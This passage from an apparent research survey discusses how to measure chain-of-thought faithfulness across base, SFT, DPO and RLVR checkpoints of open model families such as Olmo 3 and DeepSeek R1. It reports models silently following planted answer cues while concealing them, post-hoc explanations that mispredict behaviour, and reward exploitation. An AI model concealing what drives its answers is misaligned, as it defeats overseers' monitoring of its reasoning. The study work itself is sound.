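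The researchers replaced each model's explanations with ones from other model families that had given the same answer. For the leading models in each family, NSG started at about 30% to 36% and fell by only 2 to 4 points, so the borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A training stage could therefore raise NSG by teaching a model to write clearer explanations, or to make decisions that other models can guess. The difference in NSG between a model's own explanations and borrowed ones is a better guide to self-knowledge, and researchers could compute it at every checkpoint.

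The main results also concern explanations written for the user. For the Qwen3 models, raw chains of thought gave consistently lower NSG than these explanations. The chains were on average 5.4 times as long (722 words against 135), which may make it harder for a predictor to find the relevant part.

### Cases where the measures disagree

A model might read a planted answer and write, "The metadata gives C, so I'll choose C," which fully discloses the cue. But if the researcher removes this reasoning and the model still answers C, the answer's dependence on the reasoning is zero.

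*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* measures CoT-necessity, which is a model's accuracy at decoding a cue when it can write out its reasoning, minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. Most of the models could decode small logic puzzles without writing, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 points on multiplying large numbers when it had to answer immediately. Yet for every pairing of model and cue type, the model followed the cue without writing out the decoding in at most 30% of cases.

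In the opposite case, the cue leads the model to write a derivation that arrives at C because of a mistake halfway through. Correcting the mistake changes the answer, so dependence is high, but disclosure is zero because the derivation never mentions the cue.

A model that solves an equation by factoring and again by the quadratic formula has zero step necessity, because either method gives the answer without the other. Deleting both methods might change the answer, and a test that removes groups of steps would detect this. Disclosure is undefined when the question contains no cue.

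| Case | Dependence | Disclosure | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the cue, but doesn't need the steps | Low | High | High if the related questions move the cue |
| Needs the steps, but omits the cue | High | None | Low if the related questions move the cue |
| Solves the problem in two ways | Zero for single deletions | Undefined | Can be high |

A chain that looks sound can also fail to help an observer predict what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive straight on again, whatever a deletion test on the first answer might have found.

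Measurements inside a model also suggest that two reasonable measures of faithfulness can rank the same cases quite differently. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought, then removed the shared features and recorded how far the answer's probability fell. An above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median fall by only 8% over the base rate, and some features that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. A training stage may therefore raise one measure while lowering another.

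### Prompting a base model fairly

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* first put questions directly to the Olmo 3 base model, and a program could extract an answer from only about 55% of the outputs. The share rose to over 99% when the prompt was a document of worked exam solutions, with three solved examples before the real question.

An output can contain an extractable answer without usable reasoning. The base model sometimes gave the planted letter with no reasoning, sometimes answered first and wrote the steps afterwards, and sometimes rambled for tens of thousands of characters. A judge would mark many of these outputs as concealing the cue, even though they contained little or no reasoning in which to mention it. For this reason, the study draws no conclusions from its base-model figures.

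The prompt can introduce its own bias. The worked example printed in the study contains no planted metadata, so its solution mentions none, which may teach the base model to leave such metadata out of its reasoning. Comparing a base model on one kind of prompt with an SFT checkpoint on another also changes both the training and the prompt. Running the SFT checkpoint on both prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

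Xin gave every model the same three worked examples, in the exact format she wanted it to use. In early trials with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost no steps right. She then labelled the boxes and had each step restate its swap, so that the task would test whether a model could track the boxes rather than copy a format. With base models generally, it is sensible to make sure the format isn't an obstacle, then check the answer rate and accuracy before looking at faithfulness.

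The same checks are worth making after post-training, because the rate at which a model follows edits can stay nearly the same while its other responses change. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B followed 16% and 18% of Xin's edits, but invalid output rose from 3% to 24% and the share of other wrong answers fell from 77% to 55%.

### Longer chains and different questions

Suppose an SFT checkpoint writes five steps and needs two of them, while an RLVR checkpoint writes fifty and needs ten. Step necessity falls from 40% to 20%, even though the RLVR checkpoint depends on more steps. Truncating each chain at a fixed fraction of its length avoids part of this problem, but the first half of a long chain may already contain the answer. Editing one known intermediate result, as in the box puzzle, is closer to the same test at both checkpoints.

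Length affects disclosure too, since a chain that mentions everything in the prompt will mention the cue. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* examines how far models can inflate their faithfulness scores this way, and proposes two alternative measures. The phi-CCT is a correlation that rewards explanations for being more likely to mention factors that changed the answer than factors that didn't. The F-AUROC accounts for a model's ability to explain itself at different levels of detail.

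A model writing a long chain of thought may also reach its token limit before answering. The researcher must then either drop the run or count it as a failure. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* did both, and the results broadly agreed. But when unfinished runs counted as failures, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 25 points lower with a chain of thought than without one on the hardest repeated calculations, because it often ran out of tokens.

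Concealment rates for two checkpoints may also be calculated from different questions, as Young's disclosure rates for two Olmo models were, because each checkpoint follows the cue on its own set of questions. In an invented example, an SFT checkpoint follows the cue on 40 of 100 questions and conceals it on 10 of those, a concealment rate of 25%. The RLVR checkpoint follows the cue on only 10 questions, all among those 40, and conceals it on 5, a rate of 50%. If the SFT checkpoint concealed the cue on the same 5 of these 10 shared questions, disclosure has not changed on them. The rate rises because RLVR removed 25 of the 30 cases where the model followed the cue openly, but only 5 of the 10 where it followed silently.

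Using the same questions for every checkpoint is necessary but doesn't fully solve this problem. For the Olmo 3 comparison, the researchers kept only questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time, then took the 100 hardest. They sampled 20 answers per question from each checkpoint and compared results question by question. A researcher can also compare concealment only on questions where both checkpoints follow the cue, and report concealed following as a share of all questions. In the example above, that share falls from 10% to 5% while the concealment rate doubles.

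Comparing checkpoints only on questions they can all answer excludes those too hard for the weakest one, such as a base model. The remaining questions may be so easy for the RLVR checkpoint that it doesn't need to reason in writing. Low dependence on written reasoning for these questions is weak evidence about harder ones.

Han and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They score a model only on questions where the inserted argument opposes the model's own conclusion, because an unchanged answer would otherwise be ambiguous. The inserted arguments all support wrong answers, so more questions will tend to qualify for a more accurate checkpoint. They report the share of questions that qualified, which they call contrast coverage, along with the faithfulness score.

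### Judges and fading cues

Most disclosure tests use a language model as the judge, and changing the judge can reverse a comparison, as Young found for two Olmo models using three classifiers. The question the judge is asked also matters. Young asked about reliance on the hint, while *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* asked whether the reasoning referred to the planted answer or relied on it. Yet between 48% and 76% of the Olmo 3 answers that the latter's judge counted as concealed still named the planted metadata, depending on the stage.

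Some judges assess whether each step follows from those before it, which is a different property from faithfulness. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether language models can spot mathematical steps that don't follow, and its prompt calls such steps "unfaithful". A chain with no gaps in its logic would pass, even if the model had taken the answer from a cue and built the argument afterwards.

It is essential to use the same judge for every checkpoint, but the judge's error rate can still differ between training stages. Suppose true concealment is 40% at both SFT and RLVR. If the judge misses 5% of the disclosures in the SFT chains and 25% in the RLVR chains, perhaps because the later style is less direct, measured concealment rises from 43% to 55%.

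Writing style can affect how faithful and unfaithful responses are scored. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model, which scores responses for use in training, on documents making claims that conflicted with safety training. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs when the responses were simple templates that differed only in how they treated the claim. This advantage disappeared when models wrote the responses. The researchers attribute this to the unfaithful responses being fluent, well-organised corrections.

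Human checks are the obvious remedy. Han and colleagues compared their judge with people on 1,035 decisions and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.952 for identifying the conclusion of a passage). Young relied on agreement between automated classifiers, which can't reveal an error they share. High overall agreement with people could still conceal the error in the example above, so a checkpoint study should have people check a separate sample from each stage, without knowing which stage it came from.

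Predictability studies should use the same predictors for every checkpoint, because results vary with the predictor. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used five predictors. Explanations raised accuracy by about 11 or 12 points for the three weaker ones and by about 5 points for the two stronger ones. The predictors' rankings of the 18 models agreed well but not perfectly (0.75, where 1 is complete agreement).

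Cue tests also have what the same study calls the vanishing signal problem. As models follow cues less often, there are fewer cases in which to measure concealment. With 1,000 questions and a follow rate of 20%, a concealment rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. At a follow rate of 2%, there are only 20 cases and the margin is about 21 points. If the model would have chosen the cued option 1% of the time anyway, the cue didn't cause half of those 20 answers. More samples or more persuasive cues can help, as long as every checkpoint gets the same ones.

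Predictability avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a model being fooled, but a model that answers the same question differently each time can't be predicted perfectly. From repeated answers, the researchers estimated that the highest possible NSG was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, though the two models' actual scores were almost equal. A checkpoint that becomes more consistent could score higher on NSG without explaining itself any better, so the highest possible score is worth estimating at each stage.

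### Scoring the same texts under every checkpoint

Many of these problems arise because each checkpoint generates its own text. Zahraei and colleagues avoided this by collecting one set of texts and measuring the probability each checkpoint assigned to them. They studied faithfulness to a source (whether a summary reports what a document claims) rather than faithfulness of reasoning, but the method could be used for both.

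For each document, they sampled 128 summaries from the final RLVR checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and labelled each one faithful or unfaithful. They kept only documents with at least one summary of each kind. Then they scored the same summaries under the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. The score of summary $y$ for prompt $x$ under checkpoint $t$ is

$$s_t(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log P_t(y \mid x) - \log P_t(y)\right],$$

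where $|y|$ is the summary's length. Subtracting the second term reduces the advantage of wording that the checkpoint would consider likely without the prompt, and dividing by length keeps long summaries from dominating.

The faithful preference rate is the probability that a faithful summary outscores an unfaithful one for the same document, averaged over documents. The faithful preference gap is the average difference between their scores. If two faithful summaries of a document score 0.9 and 0.5 and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the faithful summary scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the rate is 75%. The gap is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25.

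This method works on a base model that can't follow instructions, and it holds the questions, the texts and the judge's labels constant. But the summaries come from the final checkpoint, so the sample may miss kinds of unfaithfulness that an earlier checkpoint often produced and later training removed. The sample also excludes documents that the final checkpoint always summarised faithfully. And a checkpoint can prefer a faithful text to an unfaithful one while rarely writing either.

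To apply the idea to disclosure, a researcher could collect chains that end in the cued answer from every checkpoint, have people check the labels once, and measure whether each checkpoint favours the chains that mention the cue. Sampling from all checkpoints would reduce the bias towards the last one, and the test would still work for a checkpoint that rarely follows cues.

Dependence tests can also use fixed text. Han and colleagues already insert the same flawed argument into every model's reasoning. However, a model may treat inserted reasoning differently from its own. When they tried a version of the test on closed models through ordinary conversation, the models often took the inserted reasoning for something the user had written. With open checkpoints, a researcher can measure this difference by having each checkpoint continue from its own chains and from those of every other checkpoint.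 Four checkpoints give 16 combinations. If the SFT checkpoint depends more on the RLVR checkpoint's chains than on its own, part of the change between those stages comes from what the model writes, and the rest from how it uses what it reads.

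## Open model families with matched checkpoints, and what changes between them

Running these tests across training requires the weights from every stage, but many developers publish only some of them. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3-32B, for example, has no public base model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its final weights, and fully open if the developer also publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

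The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes three of the four families: Olmo 3, its predecessor OLMo 2, and Tülu 3. Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe that Ai2 applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The fourth family is DeepSeek's, which includes R1-Zero and R1. In the table, an arrow means training for the second checkpoint started from the first. A teacher is any model whose text the checkpoint learned from, and a judge is a model that scored the checkpoint's responses. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are intermediate versions of R1.

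| Step | Objective | Data | Teacher or judge | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3:** pretrained → base | Next token | Web text, mathematics, code, some thinking traces | QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and others | 150–200 billion tokens |
| Base → Think-SFT | Imitation | Thinking traces with answers | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 million examples, two passes |
| Think-SFT → Think-DPO | Preference | Pairs of traces with answers | Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | Up to 200,000 pairs, one pass |
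| Think-DPO → Think 3.0 | Reward | Own responses to 105,000 prompts | Qwen3-32B judges chat | 750 steps (32B) |
| Think 3.0 → Think 3.1 (32B) | Same | Same prompts | Same | 1,550 more steps |
| Think-SFT → Instruct-SFT | Imitation | Responses without traces | GPT-4.1 and others | 2.2 million examples |
| Base → RL-Zero (7B) | Reward | Own responses, by subject or mixed | No teacher | One run per version |
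| **OLMo 2, Tülu 3:** base → SFT → DPO → final | Imitation, preference, reward | Mostly short responses | Several models; GPT-4o judges pairs | Varies with size |
| **DeepSeek:** V3-Base → R1-Zero | Reward | Own responses | None | 10,400 steps |
| V3-Base → Dev1 | Imitation | Conversational chains | R1-Zero, after rewriting | Thousands of examples |
| Dev1 → Dev2 | Reward, including language | Own responses | None | – |
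| V3-Base → Dev3 | Imitation | Reasoning and general text | Dev2, V3 | – |
| Dev3 → R1 | Reward, including preference | Own responses | Reward models | 1,700 steps |
| Qwen or Llama → distilled | Imitation | R1's outputs | R1 | – |

### The Olmo 3 base model

The Olmo 3 base model was trained on a lot of written reasoning before post-training began. About 8% of the mid-training text consisted of thinking traces, and another 6% was instruction data. Some of the traces came from QwQ-32B, which was also a teacher for the SFT stage. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write others that exercise skills such as self-evaluation and backtracking. Two-thirds of the text in the final stage of base training, which trained the model to handle long documents, came from the mid-training mix.

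Mid-training also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8, although the 100 billion tokens used were less than 2% of its training text. To measure what the traces and instructions contributed, Ettinger and colleagues trained on an earlier version of the mix with and without them, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including them raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the average over all benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7.

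The base model has therefore already trained on some thinking traces, and the SFT checkpoint has trained on more. If SFT appears to have little effect on faithfulness, mid-training may already have produced most of the effect. Researchers can test this using the model from the end of pretraining, because Ai2 released the intermediate checkpoints. That model was also trained on some machine-written reasoning if its web pages resemble those that DeepSeek collected. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that a significant number of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

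The two Olmo 3 base models differ in training as well as size. The smaller one was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens and the larger one on 5.5 trillion, with twice the peak learning rate and twice the batch size. The team ran the larger model's mid-training twice, with different random seeds, and averaged the resulting weights. The averaged model scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one run and 1.6 points higher than the other. Early trials of averaging at 7 billion parameters showed no similar gain, so the smaller base model comes from a single run. The larger model also had 100 billion tokens of long-document training, compared with 50 billion for the smaller one.

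These differences are minor compared with those between two companies' models, but they mean that a size effect measured on the base models isn't purely an effect of parameter count. Ettinger and colleagues also note that they developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one. This keeps the recipes similar, but the settings may suit the smaller model better.

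### From imitation to reward in Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 Think is the version that writes a long thinking trace before its answer. In its SFT data, QwQ-32B wrote the responses to most of the mathematics and coding problems and to prompts with precise formatting instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for general chat and safety. A disclosure test on everyday questions could therefore reflect habits learned from R1, and a dependence test on mathematics problems could reflect habits learned from QwQ.

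The SFT data also reflect a kind of reward. For one large set of Python problems, the team generated up to 16 solutions per problem with QwQ-32B and kept only those that passed test cases. They filtered responses to formatting instructions in a similar way. SFT on these responses is still imitation, but it moves the model towards successful attempts, as RLVR does, so the two stages differ less than their names suggest.

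Moving from SFT to DPO changes the objective, the teachers and some of the prompts at the same time. The traces now come from two Qwen3 models, and about 17% of the prompts come from two collections that the SFT stage didn't use. The best control is the experiment in which Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the preferred responses alone and the model got worse, because it separates the effect of the objective from that of the text, at least for accuracy. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* doesn't list the resulting checkpoint among the core models, so measuring its faithfulness would probably require repeating the training.

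The reinforcement learning stage uses about 105,000 prompts, of which 29% are mathematics, 29% precise instructions, 22% coding and 20% general chat. Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the preferred responses for the preceding DPO stage, scores each chat response between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Claiming that no reward depended on the content of the reasoning would require checking in the published code whether Qwen3-32B sees the thinking trace when it scores.

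Reinforcement learning differed slightly between the two sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team sampled eight responses to each prompt from the DPO checkpoint and removed prompts that it answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time. To save compute, they reused the remaining prompts for the larger model, so the problems were matched to the smaller model's ability. They also added a procedure to the larger model's training that skips any question on which all attempts earn the same reward.

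The loss also differed between the two sizes. The software that generates responses and the software that updates the weights assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and Olmo's final method corrects for this with truncated importance sampling. The 7-billion-parameter Think model was trained with earlier code that lacked this correction. A later repeat with the newer code reached similar performance, so the difference probably matters little for accuracy, but we can't assume the objective was identical at both sizes.

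Compute varies much more between stages than the tidy sequence of names suggests. The following estimates for the 32-billion-parameter model multiply the number of GPUs by the hours that Ettinger and colleagues report:

- One SFT run took about 9,200 GPU-hours.
- One DPO run took at most about 1,150.
- The first 750 steps of reinforcement learning took about 27,000, including at least a day lost to faults.
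- The extension to 2,300 steps took about 113,000.

Most of the reinforcement learning hours went to generating responses rather than updating weights, so comparing hours exaggerates the difference in how much the model learned. But if DPO has a small effect and RLVR a large one, the difference could still be due to the amount of training as much as the objective.

The extension that produced Olmo 3.1 Think is the cleanest step in the family. Ai2 continued its best run for another 21 days on the same prompts, so the amount of reinforcement learning changed while the size, teacher and reward stayed the same. Scores rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on the 2025 AIME and from 47.6% to 68.1% on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Performance had not levelled off when the team stopped. The 7-billion-parameter Think model has no matching extension, so the fairer comparison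 between sizes uses the 3.0 version of the larger model.

Accuracy changes little over these stages on some tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger Think model scored 95.6% after SFT, 95.9% after DPO, 96.1% after the first run of RLVR and 96.2% after the second. Over the same four checkpoints, its score on OMEGA, a harder mathematics benchmark, rose from 43.1% to 53.4%. A researcher could therefore use MATH to measure how much the model's answers depend on its written steps while accuracy is almost constant, then use OMEGA to measure how that dependence changes as ability grows. The MATH test is limited because a model scoring 96% may not need its written steps for many of the questions.

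Ai2 also provides checkpoints from within the post-training stages, labelled by step number. Researchers can use them to see whether faithfulness changes gradually or near the start of a stage. The final Think-SFT model, however, is a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates, so it is not the end point of either run.

### The Instruct and RL-Zero branches

Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a separate thinking trace. Ettinger and colleagues started its SFT from the Think-SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. In a trial at 7 billion parameters, the model trained this way had an average score of 47.8, compared with 44.5 for an Instruct model with no earlier training on thinking traces. Its responses stayed short and contained no remnants of them.

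The model card names only the base model as the parent of Instruct-SFT, although it lists both the Think and the Instruct data under the SFT stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) follows this shorter lineage, listing the base model, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and the final Instruct model in sequence. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, also pairs the 7-billion-parameter base model directly with Instruct-SFT. The step between those two checkpoints includes two rounds of SFT on about 4.4 million examples in total, the first with thinking traces and the second without. A faithfulness study would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole difference between them to the Instruct data.

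A second uncertainty is whether the published DPO checkpoint is the direct parent of the published Instruct model. The team started reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and another that gave better answers in informal testing, then chose the final model from the results. The parent checkpoint is worth confirming before attributing the difference between the two published models to reinforcement learning.

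The Instruct stages also change ability far more than the Think stages do. On the 2025 AIME competition, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 8.2% after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after RLVR. The reinforcement learning runs allowed responses of up to 8,000 tokens for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger, so differences between sizes may partly reflect these limits. In the chat preference data, the team removed response pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens, to stop DPO from rewarding verbosity.

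RL-Zero is the branch that has no teacher in post-training. Ai2 trained separate versions for mathematics, code, precise instructions, general tasks and a mixture of these, and later added 3.1 versions for mathematics and code. The versions share starting weights but differ in subject, so they can be used to compare kinds of reward data. The team also removed problems from the reinforcement learning data if they had appeared in pretraining or mid-training, which is possible only when the base model's data are known. However, the base model had already learned from thinking traces, so RL-Zero's reasoning can resemble a teacher's even though it had no teacher during reinforcement learning.

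### OLMo 2 and Tülu 3

The older Ai2 families offer more sizes but less reasoning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes fully open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter version also exists. *Answering in the User's Variety* identifies a base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoint at all four sizes. The smallest model also has a checkpoint partway through RLVR, so researchers can study it at two successive stages of that training.

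Several things besides parameter count change along the OLMo 2 series:

- The 7-billion model trained on about 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13-billion model on 5.6 trillion and the 32-billion model on 6.6 trillion.
- The 13-billion model had the highest peak learning rate, three times that of the 7-billion model.
- The two smaller models use ordinary multi-head attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The largest uses a cheaper version in which several attention heads share some of their calculations.
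- The final 7-billion base model is the average of three mid-training runs, while the 13- and 32-billion ones each average four, including one much longer run.

OLMo 2's base models were also exposed to kinds of data used in later training. Walsh and colleagues drew their mid-training text from a collection that includes 17 billion tokens of instruction data and the training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Unlike Olmo 3's mix, the collection has no category of thinking traces. OLMo 2 is therefore useful for checking whether a result from the Olmo 3 base model depends on early exposure to long reasoning.

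OLMo 2's main disadvantage is that its finished models reason weakly. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 4.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 80.6% for Olmo 3.1 Think. The OLMo 2 model writes short chains of thought and fails most problems hard enough to require long written reasoning. The family is still a reasonable choice for arithmetic or simple logic puzzles.

OLMo 2's post-training follows the Tülu 3 recipe of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The original Tülu 3 models start from Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Ai2 published the post-training data and code, but Meta did not publish the pretraining data, so outside researchers cannot check how much instruction text or reasoning the Llama base models had already seen. Ai2's training instructions are unusually complete. For SFT at 70 billion parameters, they specify a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, two passes through the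 data and the random seed, so a researcher with enough GPUs could rerun a stage with one setting changed.

The recipe changes somewhat with model size. For DPO, Ai2 lowered the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at 8 billion parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 70 billion, and chose a different mix of preference data for each size, with about 271,000 pairs for the smaller model and 334,000 for the larger. Unlike the standard DPO loss, Ai2's version divides each response's log-probability by its length, which reduces the advantage of longer responses.

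Ai2's *tulu 3 405B* describes the recipe for the largest model as very similar to those for the two smaller ones. RLVR improved the largest model's MATH score more than the smaller models' scores. DeepSeek also found that larger base models gained more from reinforcement learning. An interaction between size and objective has therefore appeared in two families, though only for accuracy. Tülu 3 is well suited to testing for the same interaction in faithfulness, since its largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as its smallest.

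### DeepSeek's two routes from one base model

DeepSeek trained V3-Base in two ways, one of which used only reinforcement learning and produced R1-Zero. Each step of that run used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run made 1.6 passes through the questions. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The reward stayed constant throughout the run, but this change could also affect how the model reasons.

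DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of conversational chains of thought to make Dev1, then applied reinforcement learning to make Dev2. It sampled many responses, kept the good ones, and combined them with general-purpose data for a second round of SFT, which produced Dev3. The first version of DeepSeek's report, from January 2025, says this round retrained V3-Base. If so, the earlier reinforcement learning affected Dev3 only through the training data, as in distillation. A second run of reinforcement learning then produced R1.

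*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each version:

- On the 2024 AIME, Dev1 scored 59.0%, Dev2 74.0%, Dev3 78.1% and the final R1 79.8%.
- On IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, the scores were 71.7%, 72.0%, 78.1% and 83.3%.

R1-Zero scored 77.9% and 46.6% on the same two tests. DeepSeek describes Dev1's mathematics score as a partial degradation compared with R1-Zero, but Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, which scored 15.6% on the mathematics test at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. Training on a few thousand examples therefore produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps. The examples were largely rewritten versions of R1-Zero's chains, so the imitation stage depended on the earlier reinforcement learning.

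The training stage from Dev3 to R1 would be especially interesting to test because it barely changed the mathematics score but raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures preference for its chat responses, from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could teach the model to exploit the reward. Comparing R1 with a checkpoint from just before those 400 steps would show how preference rewards affect faithfulness at nearly constant mathematical ability.

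DeepSeek released V3-Base, R1-Zero, R1 and the distilled models, but there are no known public weights for R1's intermediate checkpoints, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The training data for R1-Zero and R1 aren't public either. Outside researchers can therefore compare R1-Zero with R1 but can't follow R1's training stage by stage. The distilled models come in several sizes and share a teacher and a training objective, but the 32-billion-parameter model is built on Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter one on Llama, so comparing those two changes the base family as well as the size.

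### Newer releases and the problem of missing parents

Two more releases with checkpoints from separate training stages came out in autumn 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) presents fully open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that handle images as well as text. Each post-training stage has its own repository, and the 8-billion-parameter checkpoints include SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO versions. The release also includes the SFT data, the preference pairs and the larger pool of responses the pairs were drawn from. Other researchers could use that pool to build different preference pairs from the same responses and train a new branch.

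Apertus 1.5 also makes it easier to test whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning. Users can turn thinking on or off for each request, so a researcher can compare answers with and without reasoning from the same weights. In Olmo 3, this comparison requires switching from Think to Instruct, which were trained differently.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. The release includes the data mixtures, code, and checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training, long-context training, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The model comes in only one size, so researchers can't use it to measure the effect of scale, but they can use it to test whether a pattern found in Olmo 3 also appears in a different architecture.

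Labels such as "base" and "SFT" do not guarantee that one checkpoint was trained from the other. *Coopshift* assembled 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" model. The SFT version of SmolLM2, a small open model, is listed as trained from a version with an 8,000-token context, not from the published base model that the study tested. The "aligned" label also covers different kinds of training. It means DPO in four of the lineages, including Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, even though both families were later trained with RLVR. Pooling results by label would mix these differences into the estimated effect of each training stage.

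Repositories can also change, so *Answering in the User's Variety* records the exact snapshot of every checkpoint downloaded. This is a sensible habit for faithfulness studies, because a revised chat template or configuration file could change a model's responses without further training.

### Which families hold the most fixed

Olmo 3 is the best family for studying training objectives because a researcher can hold the architecture and starting weights fixed, inspect the data at every stage, and compare training routes with and without a teacher. The 3.1 extension also isolates the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning, more clearly than any other release described here does for a model that reasons at length. The family's main weakness is that it has only two sizes, which were trained somewhat differently.

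Apertus 1.5 is the next best choice because it has open data, separate training stages and a wider gap between model sizes. It could be better than Olmo 3 for tests that need thinking switched on and off, but its listed checkpoints include no equivalent of Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch. Instella-MoE offers similar control over training stages but at only one size, so it is better suited to a replication than to the main experiment.

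OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 are more useful for studying the effect of model size than their age suggests. OLMo 2 is the better choice because its pretraining data are open and it comes in four sizes, enough to show whether a trend is steady. Tülu 3 spans a much wider range of sizes and uses nearly the same post-training for each, but its base models' pretraining data are unknown. Both families are limited to tasks that weaker reasoners can do.

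Of these families, DeepSeek's holds the fewest variables fixed. R1-Zero and R1 share a base model and size, but they differ in objective, data, teachers and number of stages, and the checkpoints that would separate the effects of these differences are missing. The pair is useful because both models are capable, and they show what the two training routes produce in a much larger model than any of the Olmo releases.

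## Following one model through its training stages

The simplest matched-checkpoint experiment takes one lineage at one size and puts the same questions to every checkpoint. For Olmo 3 Think, the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints ($S_0$ to $S_3$) give three stage effects, which add up to the whole change from the base model to the finished one:

$$F(S_3) - F(S_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\left[F(S_k) - F(S_{k-1})\right].$$

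Architecture, parameter count and pretraining stay the same throughout, so they can't explain a difference between two checkpoints. Because the questions are the same too, a researcher can subtract one checkpoint's score from the other's on each question, which cancels out differences in difficulty.

The order of the stages doesn't vary. Developers apply DPO to a model that has already had SFT, and DPO might affect a base model differently. The data and the total amount of training also change along with the objective. A control for this would be a copy of the earlier checkpoint trained for equally long under its old objective, but developers rarely publish one.

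Findings from one lineage may also not hold for another. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In OLMo 2 at 7 billion parameters, the rate rose at each stage from SFT through DPO to the final model. In Tülu 3 at 8 billion, the rate was highest after SFT, and DPO lowered it. Although the two families follow much the same recipe, studying each alone would lead to opposite conclusions about DPO.

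### Planted answers in Olmo 3 32B

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Arav Dhoot, Yixiong Hao and Zephaniah Roe used this design to study disclosure in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think lineage. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, an exam set with up to ten options per question. The researchers added a block of made-up metadata that gave a wrong option as the answer and a success rate of 73%. They used only this simple cue because some checkpoints couldn't decode more complex ones. Each checkpoint answered each of the 100 shared questions 20 times, for a total of 2,000 answers per checkpoint.

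| Checkpoint | Follow rate (%) | Concealment (%) | Concealed cases that still name the metadata (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11 | 78 | – |
| SFT | 19 | 43 | 48 |
| DPO | 15 | 57 | 57 |
| RLVR | 10 | 51 | 76 |

The concealment figures include a correction for how often each checkpoint picks the same option with no cue. The fall from 57% to 51% at the last stage is not statistically significant.

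The base model's 78% is weak evidence because the worked-solutions prompt often produced an answer without usable reasoning. In a companion post, Dhoot estimates that 85% of the base model's concealing responses rambled at length without engaging with the metadata, 9% gave the answer before the steps, and 6% had no reasoning.

The base model also barely responded to the cue. It chose the planted option 11% of the time, only 4 percentage points more than without the cue. Nearly two-thirds of the answers counted as following the cue would therefore have occurred anyway.

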